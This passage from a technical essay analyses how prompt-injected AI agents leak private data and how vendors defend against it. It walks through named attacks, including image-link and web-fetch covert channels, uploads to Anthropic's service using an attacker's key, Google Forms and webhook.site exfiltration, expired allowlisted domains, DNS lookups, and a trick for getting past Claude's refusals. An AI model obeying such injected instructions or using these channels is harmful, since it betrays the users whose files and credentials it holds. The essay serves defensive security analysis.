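Other routes may still be open in products that developers build on Claude. Willison noted in 2025 that many programs paste outside text into the user's message, and web_fetch treats every address in that message as the user's own. It also accepts addresses returned by the developer's own tools, such as one that reads email. In such a product, 37 ready-made addresses in an email could therefore meet Anthropic's rule, and the July fix, as Willison describes it, does not change this.

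OpenAI's rule would have stopped Paul's attack, because his server generated the pages as Claude requested them. To let a crawler record every possible ten-character name, Paul would have needed 27¹⁰ pages (about 206 trillion) at the last level alone.

### How many bits a choice can carry

Suppose an agent may open any one of N addresses, and the attacker can see which one it opens. The fetch has N possible outcomes. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely outcomes, so one fetch carries at most

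log₂ N bits

and k fetches in a known order carry at most k × log₂ N bits. This limit holds for any code the attacker might devise, because k fetches can produce only Nᵏ different sequences. The attacker can also learn a little from the number of fetches and more from their timing, which the formula leaves out.

With ZombieAgent's 37 addresses, a fetch carries at most log₂ 37 ≈ 5.2 bits. A six-digit code, such as a bank's login code, has a million possible values, or 19.9 bits. Three fetches allow only 37³ = 50,653 sequences, but four allow 1,874,161, enough to give each code its own sequence. To use only four, the agent would have to convert the code to base 37. If it just opens the address for each digit, it needs six fetches, because it uses only ten of the 37 addresses and each fetch carries only 3.3 bits.

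An address that the agent can compose carries far more. Claude's tool accepts addresses of up to 250 characters. If the attacker's server name takes 30 characters, the other 220 can hold Base64 text at 6 bits each, or 1,320 bits in a single fetch. Forbidding composed addresses therefore cuts the capacity of each fetch by a factor of about 250.

Attackers gain little by offering the agent more addresses, because each doubling adds only one bit per fetch. Leaking a six-digit code takes two fetches with 1,000 addresses and one with a million. That reduction matters for short secrets, but a one-megabyte file would still take about 400,000 fetches with a million addresses, down from about 1.5 million.

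These limits apply to an agent that makes no mistakes. A real agent can err at any step, and a long message takes many steps. If each fetch is correct 95% of the time, six in a row will all be correct about 74% of the time, and 30 in a row about 21%. When Lan and colleagues had their agent split a secret over several requests, leakage (measured as Leak@1) fell by 73%. But they used a small model, and better models seem to have less trouble. Claude spelled out some 30 characters in a single turn, and Radware's improved attack on ChatGPT always worked. An attacker can also guess a name from most of its letters.

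### The confinement problem

Computer scientists already faced this difficulty in 1973, when many customers shared one large computer. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to run a program so that it can't pass information to anyone except its caller. For example, a customer might want to run someone else's program on confidential accounts without letting it report the figures to its owner. An agent that has read an injection creates the same problem, because it works for the user but may be following an attacker's instructions.

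Lampson collected examples of how such a program could leak information. Some computers did not let one program write to a file while another was reading it. The confined program could open a file to signal "yes" or leave it closed to signal "no", and the owner's program could read the signal by trying to write to the file. The confined program could also vary how much it calculated and how often it used the disk, so that another program could detect the difference in speed. Or it could hide information in the bill for its services, which its owner was entitled to see.

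The term "covert channel" comes from Lampson's paper, and dyb applies it to Paul's links. The links are also much like the bill in that paper. A web request is meant to tell a server which page someone wants, and the attacker gets the stolen data as part of that ordinary message.

Lampson argued that confining a program requires listing all the channels and blocking each one, but that there is unlikely to be a rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system. Microsoft ran into this difficulty with Copilot. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules ease it for one kind of channel, because they apply to every address on every site, including those nobody had thought of.

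Where a channel has to stay open, Lampson wanted the caller to determine what goes into it and the operating system to enforce this. For an agent, this could mean that Marta names the web pages before the agent reads any private files, so its requests would be the same whatever the files contained. OpenAI's rule only ensures that the addresses existed before the conversation, and the model still picks among them after it has read the files.

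Another way to enforce confinement is to add noise, for example by making the computer access the disk when no program needs it. An agent's software could likewise open all 37 addresses whenever the model tried to open one. The attacker would then learn only that the model had tried, which is one bit. But the agent would make 37 times as many requests, and nobody can tell in advance which links on a page belong to an attacker's alphabet.

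As early as 1975, Lipner objected in a reply to Lampson that closing covert channels would impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty", as quoted in lecture slides from Portland State University (2007). A vendor that won't accept that penalty can still reduce how much data such a channel can carry.

### Caching and single visits

On Embrace The Red, Rehberger proposes two ways to limit such leaks. The vendor could keep a copy of each page for a few minutes and serve that copy if the agent requests the page again, or stop the agent from opening the same address twice in a session. In both cases, the attacker's server receives at most one request for each address. If the agent spelled "hello" by opening one address per letter, the server would not receive the second "l".

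If the attacker also can't tell in which order the agent opened the addresses, they learn only which ones it opened. Each address was either opened or not, so there are 2ᴺ possible results, and N addresses carry at most N bits per session. ZombieAgent's 37 addresses could then carry 37 bits, however many times the agent tried to open them. Without the limit, eight fetches would carry more.

However, a web server normally logs the time of each request, so an agent that opens pages one after another reveals their order. If the attacker knows the order, 37 single-use addresses can carry about 145 bits, because there are so many ways to choose and order them. To reduce this to 37 bits, the vendor would have to delay or shuffle the requests.

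ZombieAgent's numbered addresses work even then. With a separate address for each digit in each position, a six-digit code needs 60 addresses, and the agent opens six of them, each once and in any order. Binary encoding needs only 20 addresses, one for each binary digit of the number. Rehberger's measures therefore don't stop a well-prepared attacker from stealing a code, but they do make the attacker prepare more addresses. Under OpenAI's rule, every one of these has to be in the crawler's index.

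Paul's nested links avoid the limits more easily, because each fetch goes to a new address and the last address contains the whole word in order. A ban on repeat visits would not have affected that attack. OpenAI's rule and the ban therefore work better together, because the rule prevents the attacker from generating new addresses during the attack and the ban prevents the agent from reusing old ones.

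OpenAI and Anthropic both already do some caching. Tenable found that ChatGPT did not browse again when asked about a page it had already opened. Anthropic caches web_fetch results to save time and says that this behaviour may change. Its later documentation describes a March 2026 version of the tool that can bypass the cache. Defenders therefore may not be able to rely on caching designed for speed.

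A vendor could go further and let the agent read only copies of pages that the crawler had already stored. The attacker's server would then receive no requests from the agent, so no data could leak through this channel. The agent would lose access to pages newer than the copies, which is one of the sacrifices that stricter settings such as Lockdown Mode involve.

### Which secrets a narrow channel protects

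How well these limits protect a secret depends on its size. The table below assumes that all possible values are equally likely. The third column counts fetches from 37 reusable addresses with the most efficient code. The last column applies when the attacker sees each address at most once and does not know the order.

| Secret | Size in bits | Fewest fetches, 37 addresses | Fewest single-use addresses |
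|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a yes-or-no question | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Six-digit login code | 19.9 | 4 | 20 |
| Name of ten characters | 47.5 | 10 | 48 |
| Number of 16 digits | 53.2 | 11 | 54 |
| Encryption key of 256 bits | 256 | 50 | 256 |
| One-megabyte file | 8 million | About 1.5 million | 8 million |

At one fetch per second, leaking the file would take about 18 days, but leaking the login code would take only a few seconds. No user would leave an agent running for 18 days to summarize the morning's mail, and the vendor would probably notice the traffic.

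Real secrets are often smaller than the table suggests. If the attacker knows that Marta's company uses one of eight banks, the agent needs only 3 bits to reveal which one. The agent can also pick out the information the attacker wants. It could read a 200-page contract and send only the price, or read a long email exchange and send only the fact that the company is for sale. A narrow channel protects the full text of a large file, but the attacker may want only one line of it.

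A short secret can also give an attacker access to much more data. In PromptArmor's attack on Copilot Cowork, the image addresses carried only download links, but the links were enough to fetch whole files. Leaked passwords and software keys have the same effect. A company that relies on a narrow channel to protect its files therefore also has to keep such links, passwords and keys away from the agent, or make them useless to outsiders.

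Vendors can cap the total leak by limiting the number of fetches. Anthropic offers developers a setting for this, which has no limit by default and is set to five in one example. With 27 links on each page, five fetches carry at most 23.8 bits. That limit would have stopped Paul's attack before it leaked the whole first name, but 23.8 bits is enough for a six-digit code if the agent encodes it efficiently. The cap applies to a single request, so the attacker could collect more if the user asked again. In one version of ZombieAgent, instructions planted in ChatGPT's memory made it leak data in every later conversation.

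Monitoring can catch some of the longer messages. Lan and colleagues warn that a defence that inspects each request separately can miss a secret the agent has split across several requests, so the software has to look at the whole sequence. dyb suggests watching for a rapid series of fetches from one site in which each address is one character longer than the last. This would have caught Paul's attack early. An attacker who knew of the check could evade it by using addresses of equal length, and the check would miss a message that took only one or two fetches.

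No limit above zero protects the smallest secrets, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question. An attacker who wants to know whether Marta's company is about to be sold can put one public address in an email and tell the agent to open that address only if the answer is yes. The request looks like any other visit to the page, and if none arrives, the attacker can infer that the answer is probably no.

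## What if an approved destination can pass data to the attacker?

An agent that installs software or uploads files can't work from a fixed set of web addresses, so its makers usually restrict which domains it may contact. Once a domain is on the allowlist, the agent can often send it large amounts of data. But a domain name shows only who runs the servers, and other people may be able to read the data sent there. Researchers have exploited this to get data out of products made by Anthropic, Google, Salesforce and others.

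### How software enforces an allowlist

A CSP enforces the list on a web page, but an agent that runs commands needs stricter enforcement because any program it starts could open its own connection. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes one way to do this.

1. The operating system cuts the command off from the network. The only way out is a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections on the command's behalf.
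2. The command gives the proxy the name of the host it wants, such as github.com.
3. The proxy looks for that name on the list. If it isn't there, the command has to wait for approval or the proxy refuses the connection.
4. If the name is on the list, the proxy connects, and the command and the server exchange encrypted data that the proxy does not read by default.

The proxy therefore relies on a name that the command supplies. Anthropic warns that a program might get around the list by domain fronting, naming a permitted domain when it opens the connection and a different one inside the encrypted request. If one hosting company serves both domains, it may deliver the request to the second.

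The allowlist also covers only traffic that goes through the proxy. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and its allowlist does not limit WebFetch, the built-in tool for reading web pages. In auto mode, Claude can ask for extra hosts for a single command, and a classifier decides whether to allow them. So the allowlist is a deterministic defence only if someone has turned on the setting that refuses all unlisted hosts and turned off the option to retry a blocked command outside the sandbox.

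The names of settings can also be misleading. Docker's *Network policies*, the documentation for the software company's sandbox, uses "allowlist mode" for a setting that permits every destination except those listed. Anyone who wants to permit only the listed destinations has to choose "denylist mode".

### Services that the attacker can also use

Suppose Marta's company keeps its documents with Google and lets her agent's page load images from docs.google.com. Anyone with a Google account can use that domain, including the attacker.

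PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes an attack on Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant. Superhuman's CSP permitted docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms, a service for online questionnaires. The owner of a form can create a link that already contains an answer, and opening the link submits that answer. PromptArmor's email told the assistant to offer the user a feedback form. The assistant put the contents of other emails into such a link and used it as the address of an image. When the browser tried to load the image, it submitted the form, and the attacker could read the emails in the form's responses. A single reply from the assistant leaked parts of more than 40 emails.

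PromptArmor reported the flaw on a Friday night in December 2025, and Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features on Monday. The attack was published on 12 January 2026, but the same technique still worked elsewhere three months later. PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* describes a malicious email that made OpenAI's Codex submit other emails to a Google form, again through an image. PromptArmor told OpenAI about this flaw in April, and OpenAI has since fixed it. Willison's *Hacking Google Bard* describes a similar attack from 2023 on Google's chatbot, whose CSP permitted images only from Google's own domains. The attacker used Google Apps Script, which lets people run their own small programs on one of those domains.

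In January 2026, researchers at PromptArmor took files from Claude Cowork by sending them to Anthropic. Cowork ran its commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that could reach only a few domains. One of them was api.anthropic.com, which programs use to access Anthropic's services. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published two days after Cowork's release, describes the attack.

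1. The user gives Cowork access to a folder of confidential property files and uploads a Word document that is supposed to teach it how to analyse them. The document hides instructions in white text one point high.
2. The user asks for an analysis, and Cowork reads the document.
3. The instructions tell Cowork to upload the largest file it can find to Anthropic's file storage. They include an API key, a password for programs, that belongs to the attacker's Anthropic account.
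4. The proxy sees a permitted domain and lets the request through. The file arrives in the attacker's account, where the attacker can ask Claude questions about it.

Cowork never asked the user for approval. The stolen file contained financial figures and parts of social security numbers. PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, for this demonstration, but in another test Opus 4.5 sent customer records out the same way.

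Johann Rehberger published the method in October 2025, in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, after noticing Anthropic's domain at the top of the default list of approved domains for Claude's code tool. Claude often refused to use an API key it found in a document until he surrounded the instructions with harmless code. Anthropic closed his report within an hour as outside the scope of its security programme. Five days later it said this had been a mistake, but Cowork came out in January 2026 with the same weakness.

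Rehberger's source puts the upload limit at 30 megabytes at a time. Sending that much data in web addresses would take about 180,000 of the longest ones that Claude's web_fetch tool accepts. A rule against composing addresses would make little difference if the agent can upload whole files to a shared service.

Google Antigravity, an editor in which AI agents write code, had webhook.site on its default list of approved destinations. Anyone can create an address on webhook.site and see the requests sent to it, which is useful for testing software. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes a web page with a fake guide to an Oracle product. Hidden text on the page told the agent to collect passwords and code, add them to a webhook.site address and open that address in the browser. Antigravity's settings stopped the agent from opening the password file with its normal reading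 tool, so the agent printed the file with a terminal command.

The attack worked only if the user had enabled Antigravity's browser tools, but PromptArmor found three other leaks that did not need them. PromptArmor did not report the flaw to Google privately because Google had already said it knew of such risks. Willison noted in November 2025 that Google listed data theft through injected instructions among the known issues it was working to fix. He advised giving coding agents only passwords for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief would gain little.

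Public code repositories are a harder case because programmers' agents often need them. Docker's documentation warns that permitting github.com permits everything on it, including other users' content. Formal's *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem* notes that secrets could leave through permitted hosts in a GitHub gist (a short text that a user publishes) or in a package on npm (a public library of JavaScript code). Formal sells proxies that inspect such traffic, but Anthropic and Docker give similar warnings about their own products. In August 2025, attackers put malicious code into versions of Nx, a software build tool, and the code published stolen credentials in public repositories under the victims' own GitHub accounts.

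### A listed domain that anyone could buy

An approved destination can also become dangerous after someone has checked it. In September 2025 the security company Noma published ForcedLeak, an attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. Many companies that use Salesforce have a web form where potential customers leave their details. An attacker could put instructions in the form's description field, and the agent would follow them when an employee later asked about that submission.

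The injected text, which Willison (2025) reproduces, asks how many potential customers there are and what colour red and yellow make, then requests the customers' email addresses and an image whose URL contains them. Salesforce's Content Security Policy blocked images from unknown domains but still permitted my-salesforce-cms.com, whose registration had expired. Noma's researchers bought the domain and received the data on their own server. According to The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025), the domain was available for as little as $5.

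Noma said that data theft "would have been impossible" without a way past the CSP, according to Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce's products. So the CSP had been a real obstacle, but one outdated line in it provided a way past. Noma reported the flaw on 28 July, and on 8 September Salesforce began enforcing a separate list of trusted addresses for its agents.

An article published by O'Reilly uses ForcedLeak as its main example of why companies should check an agent's actions with ordinary code instead of relying on input filters. It is a poor example, since Salesforce's CSP was already such a check and let the data out because its list of approved destinations was wrong. A deterministic check applies its rule every time, even when the rule is wrong, so someone still has to keep the rule correct.

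### Side effects that outsiders can see

An attacker may be able to learn private data from an agent just by observing something that the agent's request changes, without receiving the data on an account or server as in the cases so far. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code that let its WebFetch tool read anything on huggingface.co without the user's approval. Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, counts how often people download each one. An attacker could create a page on the site for each possible answer to a question, tell the agent to fetch a file from the page that matches the true answer, and see which page's download count rose. The agent would read only public files, and the attacker wouldn't need access to any server's logs.

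GitHub's image proxy had a related weakness. GitHub's CSP allows images only from GitHub's own domains, so a server called Camo fetches pictures from other sites and passes them on. Camo accepts only addresses with GitHub's cryptographic signature, so an attacker's instructions can't create new ones during an attack. In Legit Security's *CamoLeak*, a researcher had GitHub sign one image address for each letter and symbol in advance. The researcher then hid text in a proposed code change that told GitHub's Copilot Chat to "draw" a private project's contents with those images, much as ZombieAgent spelled out words with ready-made addresses.

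The images were single transparent pixels, so the victim saw nothing. Each address ended in a random number so that caching would not hide repeated letters. The researcher used this method to obtain the description of an unpatched security flaw from a private project. GitHub's signature showed that GitHub had approved each address, but the attacker read the message from the order in which the images loaded.

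Messaging apps can reveal data without any image in the agent's answer. When someone sends a link in Slack or Telegram, the app may request the page to show a preview. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* points out that this request carries the same data as a click but doesn't require the user to click. If an injection makes an agent write a link containing private data, the preview sends the data to the attacker as soon as the message arrives. OpenClaw, an agent that people can talk to through such apps, was exposed in its default setup with Telegram. A firewall around the agent wouldn't stop the leak, because the agent's traffic goes only to the messaging service, which is permitted. OpenClaw's users can prevent the leak by turning off link previews.

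### Lookups that bypass the list

Before a computer can contact a domain, it looks up the domain's numerical address through the Domain Name System (DNS), which forwards the request until it reaches a server that has the address. If the name ends in the attacker's domain, that server can be the attacker's own. The agent can therefore send stolen data to the attacker by putting it at the front of such a name and looking the name up, without opening a web page.

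Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports such a leak from the sandbox where ChatGPT runs Python programs. The sandbox blocked ordinary web traffic but still allowed DNS lookups, as The Jerusalem Post explains. One malicious prompt could make later messages and uploaded files leak. The attacker could also send commands back through the same channel and run them in the sandbox. According to Security Point Break's *ChatGPT Issue Could Have Enabled Silent Data Leakage* (2026), OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself and finished deploying a fix on 20 February.

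Anthropic's products had the same gap. Until June 2025, Claude Code ran several network commands without asking the user, including ping and nslookup, which look up whatever name they receive. Rehberger describes this leak in Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, and Anthropic fixed it 11 days after he reported it. Zenity Labs' *It's Always DNS in Claude’s Sandbox* reports that the proxy around Claude's code tool correctly blocked web requests, but that the DNS lookup happened before the proxy applied its rules.

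A single DNS lookup could carry more than 1,000 bits, because a name can have up to 253 characters. That is enough for several passwords or a 256-bit encryption key, although Zenity Labs describes DNS as limited in how much it can carry.

### Repairs

The failures fall into four groups, each with its own remedy.

| Failure | Cases | Remedy | What the remedy requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared service accepts data for other customers | Superhuman, Claude Cowork, Antigravity, public repositories | Bind requests to the user's account, inspect them, or remove the service from the list | Knowledge of what each service can do |
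| A listed domain changes hands | ForcedLeak | Audit the list | Repeated checks of who owns each domain |
| Outsiders can see a side effect | Hugging Face's download counts, CamoLeak, link previews | Turn off the feature or require approval | Finding the side effect |
| A protocol bypasses the list | DNS in ChatGPT, Claude Code and Claude's code tool | Block all traffic outside the proxy and check names before looking them up | A correctly built sandbox |

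Anthropic fixed Cowork by tying access to its own service to the user's session, much as Rehberger had suggested in October. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, now checks each request to Anthropic's service and passes on only those that carry the token issued to that machine, so an upload with an attacker's key fails. The proxy also blocks the headers used to ask Anthropic's servers to fetch outside addresses. The check must happen inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a request from Cowork from any other customer's.

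Anthropic concluded more broadly that listing a domain is better understood as granting a capability. When it permitted its own domain, it also permitted uploads to any customer's account. Its fix covers a service that Anthropic designed, where every request carries a token. But a public Google form may accept answers from people who haven't logged in, so there may be no account to check. Binding requests to the user's account also fails if that account can publish data, as a GitHub account can.

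Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a proxy that checks what Claude Code on the web is trying to do on GitHub. The agent holds only a limited password for the proxy. The proxy checks, for example, that the agent is uploading code to the branch the user chose, then adds the real GitHub password and forwards the request. This stops the agent from sending data to gists or other people's projects, as long as it has no other route to GitHub. If the chosen project is public, though, anyone can still read what the agent uploads.

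Such a proxy has to decrypt traffic that programs encrypt to keep intermediaries out. Some programs accept only a particular certificate, so they stop working behind the proxy. Docker lets users exempt the hosts these programs connect to, but its proxy then can't inspect the agent's traffic to those hosts. Each service also needs its own rules. Anthropic found that its established sandboxing tools held up well across its products but its custom allowlist proxy failed, which is a reason to use few such custom checks.

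Audits are simpler, and Salesforce carried one out after ForcedLeak. It also took back the expired domain, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports. PromptArmor's *One Key Way Salesforce Mitigates AI Risk* advises administrators to avoid wildcards that cover sites with user-generated content, and to allow images from a domain only if the agent needs them. Yet Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* uses docs.google.com as its example of a trusted address, and Superhuman's emails leaked through that domain. An administrator can trust the domain for documents without allowing images from it, but one who copies the example has to know to check whether images are allowed.

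The DNS leak has the most complete fix. Commands in Claude Code's current sandbox can't send lookups directly, because the sandbox blocks everything except connections to the proxy. The proxy looks up a name only after finding it on the list of approved destinations. This stops lookups of the attacker's domain without anyone having to recognise the data in the name.

### Asking who can see the effect

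OpenAI gives administrators a more useful test in its guidance on Lockdown Mode. It advises against letting an agent make changes through an app, even a trusted one, unless the administrator can confirm that "the side effect is hidden from a malicious actor". An app that adds a note to Marta's private calendar would pass this test, but one that posts comments on a public project would fail, even if the company behind it is trustworthy.

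The test would have ruled out webhook.site immediately, as well as Google Forms, where the attacker owns the form, and uploads to Anthropic accounts in general. OpenAI rates actions that only read data through a trusted app as less risky because they don't change anything there. But in the Hugging Face case, reading a file raised a public counter, so to be safe, an administrator would have to apply the test to reading as well as writing.

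Applying it is difficult when the service is large. An administrator can check whether outsiders see a calendar entry, but can hardly list every counter, notification, preview and log that a request to GitHub or Google might affect. OpenAI therefore treats uncertain visibility as high risk. It also says that even in Lockdown Mode, data could still leave through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques.

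### Mistakes or a limit of the approach

Many of these failures were ordinary mistakes. Salesforce left an expired domain in its CSP, Antigravity's default list included webhook.site, and the DNS leaks came from sandboxes that did not send every kind of traffic through the check. Vendors can correct such errors without changing what their agents do, and a competent audit should find most of them before an attacker does.

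Allowing an agent to reach a shared service is only sometimes a mistake. Anthropic could fix Cowork because it controlled the service, the proxy and the token. For other companies' services, a vendor has to learn what every permitted request does and notice when that changes. The default "Balanced" list in Docker's *Policies* includes AI companies' services, package libraries and code hosting sites, all of which have many customers. Pluto Security found a similar set on Cowork's list for business customers, and also found a web search that ran outside those network controls. A programmer's agent needs some of these services, so the list can't exclude every shared one.

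Visible side effects come closest to a true limit, because they are covert channels, which Lampson doubted anyone could list completely. Willison wrote in 2025 that a tool should be safe if it is restricted to domains that absolutely can't leak data, but that choosing such domains "turns out to be a tricky proposition".

An allowlist is still worth having. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a harmful prompt into Claude Code. The prompt told Claude to send the employee's cloud password to an outside server, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that a classifier had nothing unusual to detect because the user had given the instruction, and that only limits on network access and files would work. An allowlist without that server would have stopped the upload every time. The attacker would then have had to find a service on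 the list that could pass them the data, and the service's owner could have investigated the account that received it.

The strong thesis requires a guarantee that outsiders can't read the data, but a domain allowlist only guarantees which servers the agent contacts. It provides both guarantees when the list is short and the company controls every service on it, or knows exactly who can see the effects of each request. An agent that only files invoices in the company's own accounting system could meet that condition, but one that can use all of GitHub or Google can't, however carefully its makers maintain the list.

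## What does it cost to block every outbound channel?

An administrator who can't tell who will see the effects of an agent's requests can forbid the requests altogether. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode does this for much of ChatGPT, and it is the fullest version of the last-link strategy in a widely used product. Its users lose live web access and most of ChatGPT's ability to act for them. Coding agents need the network to download software, so their makers often rely on partial limits or ask the user for approval.

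### What Lockdown Mode turns off

OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode in February 2026 for its enterprise, education and healthcare plans, and extended it to personal and small business accounts in June. According to OpenAI, it changes the following features.

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | ChatGPT reads only stored copies of pages, and search results may be missing or out of date |
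| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web, but users can still upload and generate them |
| Deep Research | Off |
| Agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites | Off |
| Canvas, a workspace for documents and code | Users can't let code written there use the network |
| File downloads | ChatGPT can't download files to analyse, but it can work on files the user uploads |
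| Apps on personal and small business accounts | No live access to outside services and no changes made through apps, where these conflict with the mode's protections |

Researchers have used several of these features to steal data, including Deep Research in the ShadowLeak attack. Limiting ChatGPT to stored copies also stops ZombieAgent's character-by-character method, which can still work under OpenAI's public-address rule.

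Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT disables some features entirely because OpenAI could not give strong deterministic guarantees for them (OpenAI, *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026). Deep Research and agent mode are therefore unavailable even for tasks that involve no private data.

If Marta turned on Lockdown Mode in a personal account, ChatGPT might no longer be able to read her mailbox. She could instead upload the morning's emails as files and ask for a summary. The supplier's hidden instructions could still mislead the model and make the summary wrong, but ChatGPT would not fetch the logo that carried the bank details out.

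### What it leaves alone

Lockdown Mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. It also doesn't change memory, file uploads or conversation sharing.

In company-managed workspaces, Lockdown Mode does not automatically turn off every app. Some essential work depends on apps, so OpenAI lets administrators choose which apps, and which actions within them, remain available. Marta's administrator could let ChatGPT read her mail but not send any, so she would keep her morning summary. The administrator would have to judge whether outsiders could see the effects of each permitted action.

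Both that judgement and the configuration take work. OpenAI lists five reasons an employee in such a workspace might be unable to use an app. For example, one role may grant the employee access while the Lockdown Mode role still restricts it. Only a workspace owner can resolve that conflict, by removing the employee from the Lockdown Mode role.

OpenAI warns that data could still leave ChatGPT in Lockdown Mode. So even the most complete implementation of this strategy in a product has no full list of outbound channels, although there are far fewer to check than in ordinary ChatGPT.

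### Who should use it

In February, OpenAI said the mode was meant for "a small set of highly security-conscious users", such as senior managers and security staff at well-known organisations, and that most people did not need it. When OpenAI opened the mode to personal accounts, it also suggested using it when someone would accept fewer features for stricter protection. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, said the tradeoff was worthwhile for people at higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or what data they handle.

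The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* says the mode removes most of what makes ChatGPT's agent and research features useful. Willison had praised it for restricting data theft without making the system far less useful. They can both be right, because the loss depends on how someone uses ChatGPT. It is small for someone who mainly asks questions about uploaded documents, but someone who researches products or books trips with ChatGPT loses the reason for using it.

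Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, also inferred from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings lack robust protection against a sufficiently determined data thief. OpenAI's position implies that most users are better off accepting that risk than losing the features.

A rough calculation shows how full blocking could be worthwhile for some users and not others. Suppose it would prevent a theft that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year. For an executive whose files could cost the company $10 million if they leaked, blocking is worth $10,000 a year. For someone who would lose $5,000, it is worth $5. If the lost features are worth $500 a year to each, turning the mode on makes sense only for the executive. The least certain number in this calculation is the 1 in 1,000 chance, because nobody has good data on how often criminals attempt such thefts.

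### Coding agents and the network

A coding agent constantly needs things from outside, such as software packages and documentation. Two of the main coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, have different defaults.

| Product | Network access for the agent's commands by default | How it can be widened |
|---|---|---|
| Codex on the user's computer | None | Approval for a command, or a setting |
| Codex in OpenAI's cloud | Full access during setup, then none while the agent works | A setting for each project environment |
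| Claude Code on the user's computer | No network limit, because the sandbox is off | Not needed |
| Claude Code in Anthropic's cloud | A list of permitted domains | A longer list, or full access |

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes how Codex works without a network connection. In the cloud, a setup script first installs the packages the project needs. Before the agent starts, OpenAI cuts off the network and removes any passwords or keys the script used. Codex can still search the web, but by default it gets only results from an index that OpenAI maintains. If the agent read an injection, the injected commands would have no open connection to use and could not steal those passwords or keys.

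This arrangement fails when the agent discovers halfway through that it needs another package. The user can then open the network, and OpenAI's *Agent internet access* offers a list of 71 domains for common downloads. The list includes github.com and gitlab.com, where attackers can have accounts too. Users can also restrict the agent to web requests that normally only fetch data, which blocks ordinary uploads. OpenAI's example of a leak is a GitHub issue with a hidden command that uploads the latest commit message, a programmer's note on a change, to an outside server. The restriction would stop that command, but the agent could still put data into the address of a page it fetches.

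When Codex runs on the user's own computer, turning on network access gives the agent's commands unrestricted access unless the user also turns on a proxy that enforces a list of permitted domains. The proxy is off by default. OpenAI labels the network setting "Elevated Risk" and plans to remove the label from such features once its safeguards are good enough for general use.

When a user turns on Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code, the list of permitted domains is empty, and the user or auto mode's classifier must approve each new one. The sandbox also blocks some legitimate work. Anthropic says that most database programs can't connect through it, even to a permitted server, and that it doesn't run on Windows without an added Linux system. If the sandbox fails to start, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it.

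With the sandbox off, Claude Code relies on the model and the classifier to prevent data theft. In one test, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against this defence, but it is still probabilistic, whereas Codex's default is deterministic unless the user changes it.

Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* lists the package libraries, code hosts and cloud services that cloud sessions can reach by default. If network access is set to "None", package installations fail. The default list is long and includes every subdomain of amazonaws.com, where any Amazon cloud customer can set up storage. An attacker could therefore receive data at a permitted address, much as PromptArmor did with Google Forms. Anthropic's separate GitHub proxy would not prevent this, because the data would go to Amazon.

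Other companies offer similar choices. Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, has three levels of internet access, and Kiro's *Internet Access* recommends the most restrictive level when a task needs no outside packages. E2B, which rents out sandboxes for agents, gives each sandbox full outbound access unless the developer turns it off, according to E2B's *Internet access*.

A vendor can also supply packages without opening the network. Willison (2026), in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*, found that ChatGPT's sandbox for running code blocked general web requests but could install packages through OpenAI's own copies of the package libraries. This would help against the malicious package that Willison fears auto mode would miss. The agent might still install and run the package, but the package's code would have no general connection for sending out the stolen files.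 Maintaining these copies may be too expensive for a small vendor, and they don't help an agent that needs to read a new web page or test a program against a live service.

### Asking the user before data leaves

Many products ask the user for approval instead of blocking every outbound channel. Codex asks before it runs a command that needs the network. ChatGPT may show the user what it is about to send to a third party and ask for confirmation. According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, the small applications that ChatGPT builds in Canvas run in a sandbox that asks for consent when it detects unexpected communication. Lockdown Mode removes the option to consent in Canvas, so the user can't be talked into agreeing.

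Asking the user for permission keeps every feature available, but it works only if people refuse the dangerous requests. Anthropic tested whether they do in a study published in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran in either case.

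Only 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after answering 50 or more prompts, so fatigue worsened a review that was already poor.

Adding a human check to auto mode would have helped very little. The testers refused only 6 (5.2%) of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused a larger share, 14.6%, of the commands that auto mode blocked, so the two checks tended to fail on the same commands.

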